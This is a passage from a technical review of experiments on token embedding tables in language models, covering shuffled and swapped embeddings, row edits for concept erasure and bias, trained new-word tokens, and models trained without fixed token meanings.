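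The intensity of the fine-tuning may matter more. Wu, Liu and Potts tried seven learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), up to 8 × 10⁻⁴, trained until the scores stopped improving, and noted that the choice of rate made an important difference. *Oolong* tried only 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵ and stopped after three passes through the data, or five for the smallest datasets. These settings are normal for a model whose vectors are already in the right places. A model that has to rebuild a table of 50,000 rows probably needs larger steps, so the low rates would hurt the reinitialized models most. On MRPC, all five reinitialized columns show exactly .68 with no variation between runs, which looks as if the model gives the same answer every time. Nobody seems to have rerun *Oolong* with higher learning rates and longer training, so the size of this effect is unknown.

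The loss depends on the kind of task. Any consistent substitution preserves whether two sentences share a word, which is a strong clue to whether they are paraphrases. RoBERTa lost only 5 or 6 points at detecting duplicate questions. Judging grammar, on the other hand, depends on knowing which words are verbs and which are nouns, and there is no second sentence to compare. The losses on parts of speech and names in the BERT study fit the same pattern. MNLI fits it less well, because it also compares two sentences. MNLI may differ from SNLI because SNLI consists of descriptions of everyday photographs with a small, repetitive vocabulary, while the more varied text in MNLI gives a model fewer chances to relearn each word.

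The choice of what to permute seems to matter least. One team swapped words within a dataset, and the other swapped tokens across the whole vocabulary. But frequency matching improved BERT's results by only a few points, and swapping words instead of tokens made almost no difference to RoBERTa's results.

### Generative models

BERT and RoBERTa are small encoders that don't generate text. There is less evidence on shuffled embedding tables in generative models, and most of it comes from experiments with another purpose.

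As a control, *TokAlign* (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2025) assigned embedding rows at random when replacing the vocabulary of Pythia, a family of open models, with that of Google's Gemma. Each new token received the row of a randomly chosen old token, except for the few tokens found in both vocabularies. The team then trained the embedding tables alone, followed by the whole model. The one-billion-parameter Pythia averaged 35.4% across six tests, down from 49.6% before the change. With newly generated random rows, it averaged 35.6%. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses among four endings for a text, both versions scored about 26%, barely better than guessing. Using rows from old tokens with a similar pattern of use instead raised the average to 48.4% after the same amount of training.

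A larger Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters did no better with misplaced rows, and its score fell from 55.0% to 35.6%. Gemma's vocabulary is five times as large as Pythia's, so many new entries must have shared a row, which means this wasn't a pure shuffle. Still, the result agrees with *Oolong*'s finding that, after continued training, real vectors in the wrong places are no better than random ones. It also weakens the idea that a larger model will automatically cope better.

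In *ICL CIPHERS*, researchers at Johns Hopkins University replaced words in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Each prompt contained several solved examples, and a share of the vocabulary had fixed substitutes, so "school" might always become "apple". For comparison, they drew a new random substitute each time a word occurred. Only the fixed version can be deciphered, so the difference in performance between the two versions measures how much a model relearns from the prompt alone.

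Models usually scored higher under fixed substitution than under random substitution, but the gap was usually small. With 20 examples, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B classified 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly under fixed substitution and 64.7% under random substitution. With 50 examples, it classified 82.6% and 72.5% correctly. On WinoGrande, where the model must work out what a pronoun refers to, four models scored at most 1.8 points higher under fixed substitution, and two of them gained nothing. The 70B version of Llama scored higher overall, but its gap was no wider.

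The researchers also made the task somewhat easier by leaving punctuation alone, exchanging only tokens of similar frequency and choosing examples that contained the substituted words from the test question. In the Amazon experiment, 40% of the vocabulary kept its normal meaning. When the researchers replaced more than about 70%, the task became very hard under either kind of substitution. So a generative model can work out some new word meanings from a prompt if enough ordinary text surrounds them.

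*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), a study of reasoning models, supports the finding that word identity matters more than word order. The researchers altered written chains of reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and had models extract the answers. Accuracy stayed between 62% and 90% when the words were shuffled, but fell to between 0% and 2.7%, the same as with no reasoning, when random words replaced them. However, the replacements followed no fixed list, so they destroyed the information rather than hiding it, and relearning could not have recovered it.

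### Swapping tables between two versions of a model

The replacement tables described so far fit the layers badly. In *DKL*, Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026) tried one that fits almost perfectly. Developers often release both a base model, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which they have trained further to answer requests. The two use the same token IDs for ordinary words, and their embedding tables differ little.

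The team, mostly at IBM, wanted to add knowledge from new documents to an instruction-tuned model without damaging its ability to follow instructions. They trained a set of weight changes Δ on the base model and then added them to the instruction-tuned weights:

θ* = θ_instruct + αΔ

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that controls the weight given to the new knowledge. Δ is trained with the base model's vectors but later has to work with the instruction-tuned model's vectors. To address this, the team put the instruction-tuned embedding table into the base model before training Δ. They also replaced the output table where it was separate from the input table, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the input embeddings.

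Mistral-7B then answered 73.8% of 313 questions about a technical manual correctly, compared with 72.8% without the swap. When the program also supplied passages from the manual, it scored 86.6% with the swap and 84.6% without it. The standard error is about 2 points, so neither difference means much by itself. The swap appeared to help most when the program had retrieved the wrong passages, with scores of 79.3% against 73.1%. But the percentages imply that this happened for only 135 questions, so the gap is about eight answers. The evidence is stronger for Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, which scored 25.4% with the swap and 11.8% without it when no passages were supplied.

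Bhushan and colleagues then examined which rows mattered in Mistral. They ranked all rows by the distance between their base and instruction-tuned versions and swapped only some of them.

| Rows taken from the instruction-tuned model | Correct, with supplied passages |
|---|---|
| All | 86.6% |
| The 50 that differ most | 87.2% |
| A larger group of those that differ most | 84.7% |
| All except the 50 that differ most | 83.4% |
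| None | 84.6% |

Replacing fifty rows of the embedding table worked as well as replacing the whole table. The rows that differ most between the base and instruction-tuned models often belong to tokens that developers introduce with instruction tuning, such as the markers around a user's request. The base model never learned to use these tokens, so it makes sense that replacing their rows would account for most of the benefit. For ordinary words, the two tables are so similar that it hardly matters which one the model uses.

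The lower score for the larger group could easily be chance, since the difference between 87.2% and 84.7% is eight answers out of 313. The team suggests that a table works best when all its rows come from the same model, because rows from two models interfere with each other. But the table with 50 swapped rows is also a mixture, and it had the highest score. The team recommends swapping the whole table anyway, since this requires nothing extra.

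## Experiments that edit or add single token vectors

Bhushan and colleagues replaced embedding rows with those of a closely related model. Other researchers have edited the rows of a few ordinary words, such as "Harry", or added a row for a word new to the model. These experiments leave the layers and nearly all of the vocabulary unchanged, so they are better than shuffling rows for estimating how much of an association depends on the word's own vector.

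### Subtracting a direction from a word's vector

Researchers edited word vectors before large language models existed. Programs such as word2vec gave every word one static vector, with no layers to process it further. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that such vectors reproduce gender stereotypes. They estimated a gender direction g, of length 1, from pairs such as "he" and "she", and subtracted it from the vectors of words that should be neutral:

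w′ = w − (w · g) g

The new vector for "nurse" then has no component along g. But in 2019, Gonen and Goldberg found that most of the bias was still recoverable. Words with the same stereotype still lay close together, and a simple classifier could sort words by their former bias.

The same subtraction has even less effect in a transformer. In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) gave a 124-million-parameter transformer prompts such as "My CEO said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she". On average, the more likely pronoun was 7.02 times as probable as the other. After they removed the difference between the rows for "he" and "she" from the profession's row, the ratio was still 6.72. Tuning the amount removed for each profession didn't help.

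The paper's main subject is a different design, the Backpack, in which edits to a word's vectors have more predictable effects. Each word has 16 vectors, called sense vectors. The state from which the model predicts the next word is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the words so far, and a transformer computes only the weights:

o = Σⱼ Σₗ αⱼₗ C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense vector number l of the word at position j, and αⱼₗ is its weight, which is never negative. If a sense vector of "MacBook" raises the score of "Apple", it does so in every context where its weight is above zero. In the team's 170-million-parameter Backpack, sense vector 10 of many profession words carried the gender stereotype. Setting it to zero reduced the ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and tuning how much to reduce it for each profession lowered the ratio to 2.16.

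The team used the same property to change a fact. They subtracted the component along the vector for "Apple" from each sense vector of "MacBook" and added a matching amount of the vector for "HP". Senses that had done little to predict "Apple" hardly changed. The edited model's text about the MacBook mentioned HP and HP's Linux-based computing strategy but was otherwise normal. The evidence is a few sample texts, so we don't know how often the edit works or what else it changes.

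A Backpack has to keep its associations in the word vectors, because the transformer inside it can only choose how much weight each vector gets. It predicts text about as well as an ordinary transformer the size of its inner one, but has 46 million more parameters. Ordinary transformers have no such restriction, so an association might be in the token's embedding row, in the layers or in the interaction between the two.

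### How EMBER edits rows

The most detailed experiment on this question comes from research on erasing a model's knowledge of topics such as weapons or copyrighted books. Most erasure methods change the model's layers. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) introduced EMBER, which edits the embedding table instead. The researchers tested it on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball, heroin and the Second World War.

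EMBER first looks for directions that related tokens share. For each concept, the team took 300 sentences from Wikipedia pages about it and 300 from the rest of Wikipedia. They arranged the embedding rows of all the tokens in these sentences as the columns of a matrix A and approximated it by a product:

A ≈ ZY

The columns of Z are directions z₁, …, zₖ in the embedding space, with k = 100 for Gemma and 200 for Llama. The entry Yᵢₜ gives the amount of direction i in the row of token t. The program alternates between solving for Z with Y fixed and solving for Y with Z fixed. It also keeps only the largest 1% of the entries for each direction and sets the others to zero, so each direction belongs to a small group of tokens. The row of token t is then a sum of a few directions plus an error term:

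eₜ = Σᵢ Yᵢₜ zᵢ + εₜ

The second step selects the directions that belong to the concept. For each direction, the program divides its average absolute amount in tokens found only in the concept sentences by the same average for tokens found only in the neutral sentences, and keeps the direction if the ratio is above 2. A language model then describes what the tokens of each remaining direction have in common, without being told the concept, and a separate query checks whether the description fits the concept. Suslik and colleagues used two queries because a model told in advance that the answer should be "Harry Potter" might accept any group of words about magic.

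Few directions remain, on average 1.7 per concept for Gemma and 2.6 for Llama. Harry Potter has just one in each model. The one in Gemma groups names such as Hogwarts, Dumbledore, Voldemort and Hermione.

Finally, EMBER subtracts the selected directions F from the rows that contain them:

eₜ ← eₜ − δ Σᵢ∈F Yᵢₜ zᵢ

The strength δ sets how much of a direction the edit subtracts from a row. If a row contains 0.3 of a direction, δ = 1 removes it exactly, while δ = 50 leaves −14.7. The team tried values from 0.5 to 200 and used a separate set of questions to choose the best one for each concept. On average, erasure kept improving as δ rose well past 1, up to about 50 or 100 on Llama. EMBER therefore often reverses the component and makes it many times larger, rather than just removing it.

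The edits affect at most 174 rows per concept in Llama, or 0.136% of the vocabulary. They apply only to the input embedding table. Gemma uses the same table for input and output, so the team had to keep an unedited copy for the output.

### What the row edits did to the models' answers

The team asked each model 50 test questions per concept, once with four options and once without. They also asked about neighbouring topics, such as other fantasy novels when the concept was Harry Potter. For comparison, they made two simpler edits to the same rows. One replaced each row with the average of the whole vocabulary, and the other added random noise scaled to the size of EMBER's edit. The results for Llama were:

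| Edit to the rows | Concept, four options | Concept, open-ended | Neighbouring topics, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 67.1% | 92.4% |
| EMBER | 45.8% | 35.8% | 85.4% |
| Average row | 69.6% | 40.9% | 88.4% |
| Noise | 76.9% | 47.4% | 90.6% |

Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so EMBER removed about 65% of Llama's advantage over guessing without changing any layer. On Gemma, EMBER lowered accuracy from 73.3% to 49.4%, while the average row and noise lowered it only to about 62%.

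Replacing each edited token's row with the average row removes everything specific to the token, since all the edited tokens then have identical vectors. Llama could still answer 69.6% of the multiple-choice questions, presumably from the unedited words in the question and the options. EMBER did much more damage on these questions even though it leaves the other components of each row in place, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. The reversed component probably pushes the layers away from the concept even when the other words in the question point to it. On open-ended questions, which have no options, the average row did almost as much damage as EMBER.

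This may also explain why subtracting a gender direction had so little effect in the small transformer. That edit removed the component once, which corresponds to δ = 1, and left the other words in the prompt unchanged. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the size of the model and how the researchers found the direction.

The results also depend on finding a good direction. On eight of the concepts, Llama's remaining accuracy was 28% with k = 200 but 54% with k = 400. A weak effect from a row edit therefore doesn't show that the row was unimportant.

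Editing the row for "Harry" could easily have damaged what the model knew about every other Harry. Suslik and colleagues tested this on a Gemma model in which they had edited both the rows and the layers. The model correctly identified Prince Harry as the Duke of Sussex, but requested more context when asked who the main character in Harry Potter is.

The edits did more damage to words that belong almost entirely to one concept. After the same kind of edit, Gemma responded to "Who is Hermione?" as if the name weren't there, describing "Who is" as a very general question. After the team erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic movie. Methods that edit only the layers show the same pattern, so editing the embedding rows isn't the only cause.

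The team left the output table alone because even small changes to it severely damaged the generated text in early trials, though they give no figures. This may be because the softmax uses a score from every output row at every step, so a large error in one row can disrupt any sentence. The model uses an input row only when its token appears in the text.

### How an association divides between rows and layers

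Most earlier research located facts in the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. Suslik and colleagues trace this view to Geva and colleagues (2021), who interpreted these layers as a memory. In their view, a first matrix holds keys that detect patterns in the input, and a second holds the values the layer adds when a key matches. Dai and colleagues (2022) went further and linked facts to individual neurons.

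The EMBER experiments also tested SNMF, a comparable edit to the MLP layers. SNMF finds concept directions in the layers' activity and removes them from both weight matrices. On Llama, SNMF alone lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 43.8%, close to the 45.8% after EMBER. SNMF removed 68% of the model's advantage over guessing, and EMBER removed 65%. These add up to 133%, so they can't be the shares of knowledge stored in the MLP layers and the token vectors.

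These results make sense if recalling a fact requires both the row and the layers. The row would identify what the text is about, and the layers would supply the fact, so damage to either would be enough to cause a wrong answer. When Suslik and colleagues edited only one of the two MLP matrices, removing the keys usually erased more than removing the values, which is also consistent with this explanation.

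The single Harry Potter direction is another reason to doubt that the rows hold many of the facts themselves. A direction shared by dozens of tokens can mark them all as belonging to Harry Potter, but it's hard to see how it could also hold the answers to 50 different questions, including one about Harry's middle name. Facts about a name like Derinkuyu, which has no row of its own, must depend on the layers even more.

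Suslik and colleagues give the embedding rows a larger role, arguing that the embedding table contains conceptual knowledge that earlier methods missed. Their main evidence is a relearning test, in which they briefly trained each edited model on paragraphs about the erased concept that didn't contain the answers to the test questions. If the model could then answer the questions again, the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

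They compared SNMF with two existing layer methods. RMU trains the model to produce random internal vectors for text about the concept, and CRISP trains it to suppress features that are mainly active on such text. The table shows Llama's accuracy for each method alone and combined with EMBER, except for the relearning result for SNMF alone. On a subset of five concepts, Llama's accuracy after relearning was 54.2% with SNMF alone and 40.8% with SNMF and EMBER.

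| Method | Concept, four options | After relearning | Concept, open-ended | Neighbouring topics, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% | 4.2% | 44.9% |
| RMU and EMBER | 22.2% | 47% | 8.1% | 56.4% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% | 4.8% | 43.4% |
| CRISP and EMBER | 26.9% | 52% | 10.8% | 56.0% |
| SNMF | 43.8% | – | 10.7% | 53.2% |
| SNMF and EMBER | 29.1% | 35% | 6.7% | 56.1% |

RMU reduced the model to guessing, but a little training on related text brought it back to 70%, so RMU had mostly blocked access to the facts. Adding EMBER made every method more resistant to relearning, and SNMF with EMBER was the most resistant, with 35% after retraining.

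This doesn't prove that the facts were in the rows. The team also ran the relearning test on the subset of five concepts after editing the rows alone, and Llama's accuracy rose only from 40.8% to 52.6%. The model's layers were intact, so they still held every fact they had stored. Relearning failed to restore access to those facts, probably because a large edit moves a row far from its old position and two passes through a few paragraphs can't move it back.

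There are also easier ways around the edit. Suslik and colleagues point out that on a model with tied tables, such as Gemma, someone could copy the untouched output rows back into the input table. They also expect that editing English tokens wouldn't erase the concept for someone who asks in another language. Both possibilities suggest that EMBER blocks the usual way of accessing the facts but leaves many of them in the model.

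Adding EMBER to RMU or CRISP raised open-ended accuracy about the erased concept on both models, which suggests weaker erasure. With CRISP on Gemma, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 10.1%. But Gemma's open-ended accuracy on neighbouring topics, which CRISP alone had reduced from 81.9% to 41.9%, was 69.1% with EMBER added. The team chose new settings for each combination, mainly based on multiple-choice results. The combined versions may have edited the layers more gently, which would explain both changes, but this is a guess.

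### Teaching a frozen model a new word

An experimenter can also add a row to the embedding matrix for one new token and train only that row. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) proposed this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* as a way for people and models to share new concepts, and called it neologism learning. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, its behaviour on text without the new word stays exactly the same.

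Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on Gemma-3-4B in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a request such as "Give me a ~short answer" to ordinary questions, where "~short" stands for the new token, and paired each question with a response of the desired kind. The new token's row started as a copy of the row for a neutral word such as "accurate". They trained it on 2,100 examples, then measured how far the new word moved Gemma's behaviour from normal (0%) to that of the training examples (100%).

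The team then asked Gemma what the new word meant. For a word trained on wrong answers, one of Gemma's descriptions was "like a digital shrug". To check whether such descriptions were accurate, the team replaced the new word in the prompt with the description, or with a synonym Gemma had suggested, and measured the behaviour again.

| What the new word should produce | New word | Description | Best synonym |
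|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Nobody had trained Gemma to describe the words, so its layers could relate a new vector to existing vocabulary without any adjustment. However, Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the descriptions by condensing Gemma's answers to twelve questions. Those answers sometimes displayed the behaviour as well as describing it, so Gemini could have identified the behaviour from these examples rather than from Gemma's descriptions of it.

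Some of the synonyms make little sense to a person. Gemma once suggested "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. When the team asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average response shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini's median response also fell, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models evidently associated "lack" with brevity before anyone added a token, and the new row revealed that association.

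Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, repeated the experiment on Mistral 7B with one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. On the same scale, the words reached 95.5% and 69.2%. Giving Mistral the instructions used to write the training examples reached 94.8% and 85.7%. The new rows thus drew on abilities that Mistral already had and that ordinary instructions could elicit about as well.

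When the prompt contained both words, the score for short answers fell to 84.5% and that for child-friendly answers to 23.4%. Park and colleagues had trained each word separately, so neither row had been adjusted to work with the other. The Gemma team had more success when they trained three new words together on examples that combined them.

In the Gemma experiments, the model could read a new word but not write it. Park and colleagues allowed Mistral to write the new word, although it had never appeared in the training responses. When they asked about the children's word, the model occasionally invented terms such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", which they suspect were failed attempts to produce it. If so, a model can learn to understand a token from its input row without learning to write it.

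Worked examples in a prompt can get a model to adopt an altered fact. Youssef, Seifert and Schlötterer (2026), in *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, trained special tokens to replace those examples. Across three models, the tokens did about as well as the examples or better, with small negative effects on neighbouring facts.

### Storing a whole text in one vector

Besides a style of answering, a trained vector can hold a specific text. In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) added a token with a randomly initialized embedding row and trained only that row on a single text. They stopped training when the model could reproduce the text exactly from the token alone, or after 3,000 steps.

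Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 60 passages in the three main test sets, and the longer passages averaged more than 200 tokens. Smaller models often failed. Of 20 passages that were each 1,000 characters long, the 3-billion-parameter Llama reproduced 7, the 1-billion-parameter Llama reproduced 1, and GPT-2 reproduced none. GPT-2 reproduced 11 of 20 when the passages were 100 characters long.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, looked for the limit. A vector of d numbers with b bits each can distinguish at most 2^(db) texts, so for a vocabulary of |V| tokens the longest text L it can store in general satisfies

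L ≤ db / log₂|V|

For Llama 3.1 8B, whose token vectors have 4,096 16-bit numbers and whose vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, this gives about 3,860 tokens. The longest book passages that the model could reproduce with at least 99% accuracy had 1,568 tokens. Stories published after the model's release gave the same result, so the model hadn't simply memorized the books during training.

The model can predict part of any normal text without the vector, though, so Kuratov and colleagues also tested random sequences of words. The limit fell to 792 tokens. By their measure, the vector reduced the model's uncertainty by about 4,900 bits for book passages and 4,500 for random words. The limit therefore depends mostly on how unpredictable the text is, and much less on its length.

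These vectors show how much a single row can make frozen layers do, but they reveal little about what ordinary rows contain. Training fitted each one to a single text, whereas the row for " Paris" has to work in every sentence that mentions the city. Sastre and Rosá also couldn't get the model to use the stored text for anything except reproducing it, and they suspect that answering questions about it would require further training of the model itself.

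## Experiments that train models without fixed token meanings

The row edits and shuffles described so far start from a finished model, whose layers were trained together with one embedding table. Researchers have also trained models from scratch on duplicated vocabularies or on vectors that carry no meaning. These experiments can show whether a language model needs stable, meaningful token vectors to learn associations at all.

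### Two copies of English

Google trained its multilingual BERT on Wikipedia text in 104 languages. Developers can fine-tune it on a task in English and then use it for the same task in Spanish. One early explanation for this transfer was that the languages share some tokens, such as numbers, and that these help align the vectors of other words across languages.

*Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (K, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with Fake-English, an invented language made by adding a large constant to the Unicode number of every character in English Wikipedia. Fake-English has the grammar, word frequencies and meanings of English but none of its characters, so every word gets new token IDs and new embedding rows. BERT never receives the Unicode numbers, so it can't undo the shift by subtracting the constant.

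The team trained a BERT model on both versions, then fine-tuned it on Fake-English examples from XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI on which guessing scores 33%. The model scored 78.0% on Fake-English questions and 77.5% on ordinary English ones, despite having seen no labelled examples in ordinary English. In other models that paired English with Spanish, Hindi or Russian, replacing English with Fake-English lowered the XNLI score in the second language by only 0.5 to 1.4 points.

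Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, made the copy more directly, by tokenizing the text first and then adding 2,048 to each ID, so the copy of token 195 is token 2243. They trained a very small BERT on both versions of an easy-to-read New Testament and measured how accurately they could match a word or sentence with its copy by comparing vectors. Their multilinguality score averages four of these accuracies, two from before the first layer and two from layer 8. The trained model scored .70, and an untrained model scored 0. Using vectors from before the first layer, they matched 88% of words correctly.

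### Why the copies align

The permutation result implies that a model could learn two unconnected copies of English and predict both equally well. Dufter and Schütze suggest that a small model aligns the copies because it has few spare parameters. If a word and its copy have similar vectors, the same weights can process both.

The copies also share some points of reference, even though they have no words in common. BERT adds the same position vectors to both and uses the same special tokens, such as the one that hides a word. During training, it also replaces some words with random tokens, which can come from the other copy. Dufter and Schütze removed these links one at a time and together:

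| Change | Multilinguality score |
|---|---|
| None | .70 |
| No random replacement | .68 |
| Separate special tokens | .66 |
| Separate position vectors | .30 |
| All three changes | .12 |
| Reversed word order in one copy | .01 |
| Much larger model | .58 |
| Much larger model with separate position vectors | .01 |

These changes hardly affected how well the models fitted their training text, so the low scores don't come from a failure to learn the language. Reversing the word order led to low scores even though it preserves which words are neighbours. Dufter and Schütze think this happens because a word that usually comes first in one copy comes last in the other, at a position that depends on the length of the sentence.

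K and colleagues found a milder effect when they shuffled words at random. With the heaviest shuffling, XNLI transfer from Fake-English to Spanish fell from 70.9% to 62.5%. When they generated random sentences that preserved only the word frequencies, it fell to 35.4%, close to guessing. Word frequencies alone therefore don't align two languages. The training text must also show which words occur together, and in the New Testament experiment, alignment also required roughly matching positions.

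Matching text helped too. When Dufter and Schütze gave each copy a different half of the New Testament, the score fell to .25.

### Facts that stay in one copy

Generative models trained on two copies of English can keep them almost completely separate. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, added invented facts to the training text, such as that a company named Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each copy. The team then asked multiple-choice questions in copy A and fitted the equation

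accuracy in A = α + β_A N_A + β_B N_B

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of times a fact appeared in the two copies. The ratio β_B / β_A measures how much it helps to have seen the fact in copy B, compared with having seen it in copy A. A ratio of 100% would mean that the copies share facts perfectly.

Averaged over both directions, the ratio was −2.6% for a model with 360 million parameters and −1.5% for one with 7 billion, both effectively zero. It was still −0.1% when both copies had the same text apart from the invented facts. The model had learned English separately for each set of tokens. The two halves of the embedding table had a similar structure, and a linear map could largely convert one into the other, but a token and its copy didn't have similar vectors.

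Gaber and colleagues then forced each token and its copy to share part of their vectors. Sharing 20% raised the ratio to only 8.6%, but sharing 50% raised it to 82.7%. In another run, each pair started with identical vectors that training could change independently, and the ratio was 78.6%. They conclude that training works against alignment, but two vectors that receive different random updates will drift apart even if nothing pushes them apart.

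It isn't clear why the BERT copies aligned and these didn't. Part of the reason may be that K and colleagues tested a skill, while Gaber and colleagues tested individual facts. That can't explain everything, because Dufter and Schütze found matching vectors where Gaber and colleagues found none. The generative models are also much larger, and Llama-style models encode position inside attention instead of adding a position vector to each token. The table above suggests that both differences could matter. Training time could matter too, since the small BERT was trained on its text 100 times and aligned the copies late, when its predictions had almost stopped improving.

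*The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) treats transfer between such copies as an upper limit for transfer between real languages, because the copies differ only in their symbols. But Gaber and colleagues measured ratios of 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian, slightly more than for two copies of English. The limit applies only to languages that share no tokens, and real languages usually share some. When the team replaced Arabic words with English tokens from a dictionary before training, the ratio rose to as much as 12.6%.

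So a renamed word's new ID doesn't inherit the old ID's associations just because it appears in the same kinds of sentences. In Gaber's models, facts transferred between two tokens only when their embedding rows were largely the same.

### New vectors for every text

In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, no token has a fixed vector at all. A lexinvariant model assigns the same probability to a text under any consistent renaming of its tokens:

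p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(π(x₁), …, π(xₙ)) for every permutation π

It must therefore give "aab" and "bba" the same probability.

To build a model without fixed token meanings, the researchers draw a random vector for every token at the start of each training text and use the same vectors for input and output. A token keeps its vector until the end of the text and gets a new one in the next. The embedding table therefore can't carry information from one text to another, so everything the model retains from training must be in its layers.

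In theory, such a model can treat each text as a message in an unknown code. It considers every possible permutation, predicts the next token under each, and weights the predictions by how well each permutation fits the text so far:

p′(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_π p(π⁻¹(xₙ₊₁) | π⁻¹(x₁), …, π⁻¹(xₙ)) · P(π | x₁, …, xₙ)

Suppose a language has only two texts, "ababab" and "babbbb", which are equally common. The letters "aba" could begin either "ababab" or "babbbb" with its letters swapped. The first would continue with b and the second with a, so the model gives each letter a probability of one half. If the next letter is b, only the first reading is still possible, and the model can predict the following a with certainty.

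The researchers prove that, with high probability, the average difference between this ideal model and the true distribution falls below ε once the text has about d/ε⁴ tokens, where d is the vocabulary size and logarithmic factors are ignored. By this bound, halving the error could take 16 times as much text, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens could need 250 times as much text as one of 128 characters.

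The gap between the lexinvariant model and an ordinary one also depended heavily on the vocabulary. The researchers trained models with 150 million parameters and compared their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain as it is. With single characters as tokens, the lexinvariant model's perplexity initially exceeded the ordinary model's by about nine times the ordinary model's average. After 511 characters, it was 3.38 against 2.00. With 32,000 tokens, the gap shrank much more slowly, because most tokens rarely occur twice in such a short text. It closed faster on computer code than on Wikipedia text, since code has a more regular structure.

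To see what the model had inferred, the researchers froze it and trained a small network to read the real characters from its last hidden states. By the end of a text, this network recovered the hidden assignment of letters with 99.6% precision. In one test, they replaced every b in a story with z, so a man named Joe lost his "zat". At first z could plausibly stand for b, h, c or m, but by the end b was clearly the most likely.

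The model without fixed vectors also did better on tasks where symbols have no usual meaning. It answered 91.8% of lookups in a table of random characters correctly, against 48.5% for the ordinary model. But the researchers say full lexinvariance is far too strict for most practical uses, since a prompt would have to define every word it needs.

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on algebra problems in which each token stands for a different element from one problem to the next. The models reached nearly perfect accuracy, and the team identified three methods the models used. One attention head copies answers, so that a known result for "a times b" can also answer "b times a". The models also recognize the element that leaves others unchanged, and they rule out answers that don't belong to the group of elements in the problem.

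### Pictures and binary codes instead of learned rows

A token vector can also be stable without being meaningful. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) made a picture of each token's characters, shrank it to a square, such as 32 by 32 pixels, and converted the pixels to a vector with a standard statistical method. These vectors stayed frozen while the rest of the model learned. For comparison, Bochkov trained models of the same design on the same data with ordinary learned embeddings.

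Models with up to 500 million parameters had almost the same error during training whether their embedding rows were frozen pictures or learned. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, one model with frozen pictures scored 22.29% and its counterpart with learned rows scored 11.37%. Bochkov argues that learned rows suffer from "representational interference" because they must encode both a token's form and its meaning.

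The MMLU scores are poor evidence for this because both models scored below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. A score of 11% suggests that a model often fails to give a usable answer, which has little to do with reasoning. Two other frozen models, which used Mistral Nemo's vocabulary, scored 8.0% and 5.1% on the astronomy questions, lower than any of the models with learned rows.

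The pictures also carry some useful information, since words with similar spellings often have related meanings. To test this, Bochkov replaced the pictures with random black and white pixels. The model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly.

In *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table*, Bochkov (2026) later used an even simpler input, each token's ID in binary. With 65,536 tokens, 16 bits are enough, and the program repeats them to fill the vector. ID 734 becomes 0000001011011110, or the same bits in reverse order. Averaged over three runs, these models reached a perplexity of 2.36, compared with 2.44 for models with learned embeddings. Bochkov doesn't claim that the codes are better, and the difference is smaller than the spread between runs of the same kind.

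The learned table did perform better at a larger scale. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026), Bochkov trained five models with 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters on 100 billion next-token predictions each. He scrambled the assignment of codes to tokens in one fixed-code model, added a layer to another to make up for most of the missing parameters, and rescaled the codes in a third to the usual size of an embedding row. PIQA tests whether a model can pick which of two ways to do an everyday task would work, and LAMBADA tests whether it can predict the last word of a passage.

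| Input vectors | HellaSwag | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rows | 57.8% | 72.7% | 47.7% |
| Binary codes | 52.4% | 70.5% | 42.8% |
| Scrambled codes | 51.4% | 71.2% | 42.3% |
| Binary codes, extra layer | 52.9% | 70.5% | 42.9% |
| Rescaled codes | 53.3% | 71.5% | 44.5% |

Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between the fixed codes could be random. But all four did worse than the learned rows on all three tests, and the extra layer didn't eliminate the difference. On MMLU, every model scored close to chance, including the one with learned rows. The advantage that Bochkov reported for frozen vectors in 2025 did not reappear.

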